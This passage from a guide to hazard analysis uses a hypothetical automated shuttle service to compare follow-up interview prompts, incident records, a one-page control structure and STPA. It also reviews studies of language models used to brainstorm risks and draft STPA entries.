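| A follow-up call with prompts | 8 person-hours | Unreported near misses, safeguards that have weakened, unclear authority |
| Incident records and published lists | 2 days | Dangers that people elsewhere already know about |
| A one-page control structure | 3 days | Conflicting commands, missing feedback, tasks that nobody holds |
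| An STPA of the worst loss | 3 weeks or more | Dangerous interactions between parts that all work |

### A follow-up call with prompts

The interview script already includes prompts about particular places and moments, such as the depot at night. The team can use a follow-up call of about 20 minutes to ask about the kinds of danger experts tend not to name. The answers here are invented.

| Prompt | Answer |
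|---|---|
| What goes wrong so often that nobody reports it any more? | An operator says the video freezes for a second or two most mornings |
| Which safeguard has become weaker since your own service opened? | A maintainer says staff used to clean the lenses daily and now do it weekly |
| If all six shuttles had to stop now, who would give the order? | The operators say the manager would, and the manager says the town would |
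| Suppose every part works and everyone follows the procedure. How could someone still die? | A designer mentions that the software ignores the flagged patch for three seconds |

The third prompt asks experts to name who can stop the service, because most would probably say yes if asked only whether this is clear. The experts give two different names, and someone has to compare the answers because neither sounds worrying alone.

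The designer's answer to the last prompt is only half a scenario without the delayed video, so it would help to have an operator on the same call for that prompt.

There is some evidence that prompts work. The surgeons who described an emergency airway procedure recalled more of it when an interviewer prompted them. In *Triangulating the future*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) asked experts on traffic safety and automation what new situations might arise between cyclists and automated vehicles. The experts named phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes suddenly for no apparent reason. But nobody interviewed a similar group without that prompt, so the experts might have named it anyway.

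### Incident records and published lists

The team should show experts records and lists only after they have answered from memory, because people tend to choose from whatever is in front of them. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) give similar advice about language models in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. After ten workshops with 54 participants, they recommend that the model offer only hints in the early stages, and only when people are stuck or have run out of ideas. A published list could distract people in the same way.

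Records of real events are easier to find for some systems than for others. Berge and colleagues note that 546 collision reports involving automated vehicles were public in California by early 2023, though manufacturers kept most of their databases private. The shuttle team can search the public reports for sequences of events that none of its experts described. A team working on an AI system could use MIT's AI Risk Repository, the source of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate. Its entries are more general than collision reports, so the team would have to work out how each applies to its system.

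A team can also gain from combining sources. Berge and colleagues wanted realistic scenarios for testing how cyclists and automated vehicles interact. They reviewed 16 publications, held two group interviews with a total of eight experts in the Netherlands and Norway, and then surveyed the same experts, which gave them a list of 20 scenarios.

The scenarios in the literature most often had one cyclist and one car meeting at a T-junction in a town, in daylight and on a dry road, with a clear view of each other. None of the 16 publications specified rain, snow or darkness. The experts recommended studying rain and night-time conditions and described 14 scenarios, including phantom braking, a car door opening into a bike lane, and a tram or car coming up behind a cyclist riding between tram tracks.

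In the survey, experts rated how likely each of the 20 scenarios was to end in an accident. A vehicle turning right across a cyclist's path scored highest, at 4.38 out of 5. The experts expected only two scenarios, including phantom braking, to become more common with automated vehicles.

The ratings need some caution. A team that dropped the lowest-rated scenarios would have dropped the one with a vehicle approaching from the side, which scored 1.88, the lowest of all. Yet research that Berge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of Europe's fatal cyclist accidents to vehicles coming from the left or right. The low score may still be accurate, because a common type of encounter can cause many deaths even if each encounter is fairly safe, but some experts complained that the drawing didn't give enough information.

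The experts' written comments were sometimes more informative than their scores. On average, they expected right-turn conflicts to become rarer because sensors can cover a driver's blind spot. But in the comments they noted that automated shuttles have had trouble detecting cyclists when turning right. In an Oslo study, when a shuttle turned right across the path of a cyclist who was riding straight on, it didn't give way 38% of the time.

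The survey went to the same eight people, so it couldn't reveal anything they had all overlooked. Berge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include everyday cyclists, who might have added other scenarios.

The shuttle team could use these 20 scenarios as its published list. None of the 20 risk factors from its interviews involves cyclists. Three experts named hard braking for harmless objects, but they were thinking of passengers falling inside the shuttle. After reading about phantom braking, the team adds a cyclist riding close behind. It also adds the right turn and records that both came from a published source.

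### A control structure on one page

The team can find out who gives orders to whom without the supplier's documents. It can draw a control structure of the whole service on one page if it leaves out the inner workings of each part. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, suggests starting with a simplified diagram like this and adding detail only where the analysis needs it. The team labels each arrow with the command or information it carries.

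Written out as a table, the shuttle team's page looks like this:

| Who is in control | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| The town | To the company: the contract, which the town can end with three months' notice | Monthly figures on delays and accidents |
| The manager | To the operator and the dispatcher: shifts and procedures | A log at the end of each shift |
| The dispatcher | To the shuttles: which trips to run | Each shuttle's position and delay |
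| The operator | To the shuttles: "proceed" | Video, speed, position and requests for help |
| The driving software | To the motor, brakes and steering | Sensor readings |

The dispatcher's job is to keep the service on time. Nobody on the panel does that job, and none of the twelve experts mentioned it.

The team first looks for anything that takes commands from two people. The dispatcher and the operator both send commands to the shuttles, but no arrow connects the dispatcher and the operator. The dispatcher can therefore reassign shuttles without knowing that the operator is handling an emergency.

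Suppose a passenger collapses in a shuttle that has stopped just past the tram line, and the operator is on the phone to the ambulance service. The dispatcher sees only that the shuttle is late and sends another to take over its trips. The second shuttle pulls up behind the first, stops on the tram line and requests help, but the operator is still on the phone. The company could prevent this by giving the operator an "emergency" button that blocks reassignments until the operator releases it.

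Next, the team looks for commands that the service needs but the page lacks. Nobody listed on the page has the authority to suspend the service. The operator can keep one shuttle waiting by not sending "proceed", but this doesn't stop the other five. The manager controls shifts and procedures. The town can end the contract, but that takes three months.

If an operator saw two shuttles slide past their stops on an icy morning, they would have to call the manager, who would have to call the town, while all six shuttles kept running. A clause in the contract could let the operator suspend the service without asking anyone and exempt the company from penalties for the missed departures. The console would also need a command that brings all the shuttles to a safe place, since stopping them instantly could leave one on the tram line.

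In the invented data, no expert named either problem. Their conflicting answers about who would give the stop order hinted at the second, but each expert believed that somebody had the authority to give it.

Hong and colleagues found a similar gap in their own design for the hiking app. They had added a monitoring dashboard, but when they checked the design, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard regularly.

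Most of the work is finding out how the system really operates, and the amount of work can vary a lot. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. For an algorithm that warns of infections in premature babies, the researchers relied mainly on one meeting and a published article. For automated insulin injection, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For image generators, they needed eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The shuttle team has already done twelve interviews, so it should need only a few more calls.

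One of those calls should be to the dispatcher. Everyone on the page should check their own row, because the team may have misunderstood something. The dispatcher might say, for instance, that they always phone the operator before reassigning a shuttle. The company could then add this step to the written procedure so that the next dispatcher does it too.

A one-page diagram is too coarse to show the software's three-second window, which falls within a single row. Like any control structure, it could also miss the battery fire in the depot.

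### An STPA of the worst loss

If the team has a few weeks, it can carry out all four steps of STPA for the loss that worries it most. It has to define that loss more narrowly than "death or injury". For example, if it analyzes only deaths in a collision between a tram and a shuttle, it has to study only one crossing.

1. State the loss and the hazards that could lead to it. For the tram collision, these are a shuttle standing on the tram line (H-2) and a shuttle moving into the path of a tram, which is a special case of H-1.
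2. Draw a detailed control structure, but only of the parts that can put a shuttle on the crossing or get it off. The team needs the supplier's documents for these parts alone, and may get them sooner than the full set.
3. List the unsafe control actions for each command in the diagram, as in the earlier table for "proceed".
4. Write loss scenarios for every command that could create one of the hazards. Berger explains that STPA considers the worst case, so the analyst doesn't count on existing safeguards to work.
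5. Write down everything outside the analysis, such as pedestrians, maintenance and the depot.

The second step leaves about five commands: the operator's "proceed", the dispatcher's reassignment, the software's commands to drive and to brake, and the signal that holds shuttles back when a tram is coming. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios for 20 commands. At the same rate, five commands would produce at most 20 unsafe control actions and 80 loss scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, the team could discuss all 80 in 20 hours.

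The analysis could also connect information that the interviews left separate. One expert said that the tram signal sometimes goes dark. When the team asks what happens if the signal's command is missing, it has to find out what the shuttle does at a dark signal. If the software stops the shuttle only for a red light, the shuttle will drive onto the crossing even though it is working as designed.

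Berger advises making each boundary decision deliberately and consulting people who know the system, because a part studied in isolation can lose its context. If the shuttle team left out the dispatcher to save time, for example, it would miss the case where a shuttle stops on the tram line during an emergency. Berger also recommends that someone experienced in STPA lead the work and do the writing, and that the team include at least one expert on the system. The town may have to hire the STPA lead for a few weeks.

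### What a language model can add

A language model can suggest risks for workshop participants to consider, or draft parts of an STPA for an analyst to check. Researchers have tested both uses, but have mostly assessed the models' output rather than what it left out.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had a language model play people with a stake in an AI chatbot companion, such as a parent, a policy maker and a clinical pharmacist. Each simulated stakeholder suggested others who should take part. The software then linked the stakeholders in a network, and each one listed risks after seeing the risks listed by those it was linked to.

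To test whether the resulting list helps real people, the researchers recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and formed 11 teams. Six teams received a report with risks from the simulation, and the other five received a report with the same number of risks, written by AI practitioners in earlier workshops. Every team then did a Futures Wheel exercise, in which people write down the immediate consequences of something, then the consequences of those, then a third round of consequences.

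| Average number of risks per team | With the simulation's list | With the practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second round | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third round | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The whole gain was in indirect consequences. This could be useful for a safety team, since experts in an interview have little time to think several steps ahead. But it isn't clear whether the extra risks were plausible or serious, because Zhou and colleagues counted the teams' risks and sorted them into categories, but nobody rated them. They also report no significance test, and with only 11 teams, one or two talkative teams could have changed the averages a lot.

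The practitioners' list might also have inspired more ideas if its entries had overlapped less. It included two about difficulties with legislation and two about physical or mental health harms. Since every team started with a list, the study can't show whether either list was better than none.

In a separate test, five outside experts rated the simulation's risks as more novel than those from a single model, and no less plausible. However, this comparison used only risks that matched one of the 244 the practitioners had named, so it is weak evidence about risks that only the simulation raised. As a rough measure of what the software missed, 56% of the practitioners' risks matched nothing that any version of it had produced. Zhou and colleagues warn against giving the simulation's output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

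A chatbot companion may also be an unusually easy subject, because so much has been written about chatbots. In the workshops by Govers and colleagues, AI assistance improved the assessment of a chatbot companion but not of a system for allocating donor kidneys, which requires more specialised knowledge. The shuttles are probably more like the kidney allocation system. A model's training data may cover automated vehicles well, but it can't include the fact that the operator in this town skips the video check on busy mornings.

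When a language model drafts an STPA, the error rate depends on the model and on who marks the output. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 78% of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 12% correct but useless, and 10% wrong. They judged 98% of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

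The second figure is too high. The prompt also included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. One was about a satellite failing to collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. If those 22 don't count as useful, only 27 of the 50 (54%) do. That is close to the results of two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, in which about half or less of a model's output was correct.

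The model did better at checking existing work. It found links between hazards and losses that were missing from examples in the STPA handbook. For instance, the handbook didn't link the hazard of a nonpatient receiving radiation to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

Models newer than GPT-4o should make fewer mistakes. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the stronger of two pairs of models derived 18 of 21 principles of good analysis from a description of the paper's own STPA tool, and the weaker pair derived 12. The tool also doesn't rely on the model to be thorough. It creates an empty slot for each of the four ways a command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, though the count doesn't show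 how many were right.

Missing entries are harder for an analyst to notice than wrong ones, which can be deleted. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, a 2026 study, is one of the few to measure omissions. Models identified the parts of a control system from a written description, and software then combined them with the ways each could be unsafe. The share of correct items that the models found, called recall, levelled off at around 92%. That is a good result, but it only covers what the description contains. If the shuttle team's description left out the dispatcher, even a model with perfect recall would leave out the dispatcher.

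The shuttle team could therefore use a model to fill in the table for the tram crossing, have an analyst check every entry, and use the model to look for gaps in the analyst's work. The team shouldn't have the model draw the control structure from documents alone, because any mistake there would carry over into the rest of the analysis.

### What an honest record of the exercise includes

Someone who reads the final list needs to know how the team made it. This record for the shuttles would fit on a page.

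| Item | Entry for the shuttles |
|---|---|
| Who answered | Two designers, three remote operators, two maintainers, a manager, two incident investigators, a tram driver and a trainer of blind residents |
| Who is missing | Dispatchers, cyclists, and anyone who declined, with the reason if known |
| Exact question | The full wording, with the page of planned safeguards attached |
| Cap | Three to five answers each, with later answers recorded separately |
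| Result | 52 answers, which the team merged into 20 factors, with a list of doubtful merges |
| Rare answers | All eight factors that only one expert named |
| Estimate of missing factors | Probably at least eight, or between four and 17 depending on two doubtful merges |
| Later additions | Each new factor, and whether it came from a prompt, a published list, the control structure or the limited STPA |
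| Use of AI | The model and version, the prompts, and who checked the output |
| Not to be used for | Claiming that the service is safe, or ranking dangers by the number of experts who named them |

The entry on AI is based on problems that Tetteh and colleagues describe. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". If nobody records the prompts and the model's version, a later reviewer can't trace where the citation or requirement came from. Their tool logs every request to the model and doesn't produce a report for distribution until someone has fixed the errors it detects or given a written reason for overriding them.

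The team also shouldn't subtract its later additions from the estimate of eight missing factors, because that estimate covers only what similar experts might have named. The dispatcher's reassignments and the lack of anyone who can suspend the service may not be among the eight, so the team could add both and still be missing all eight.
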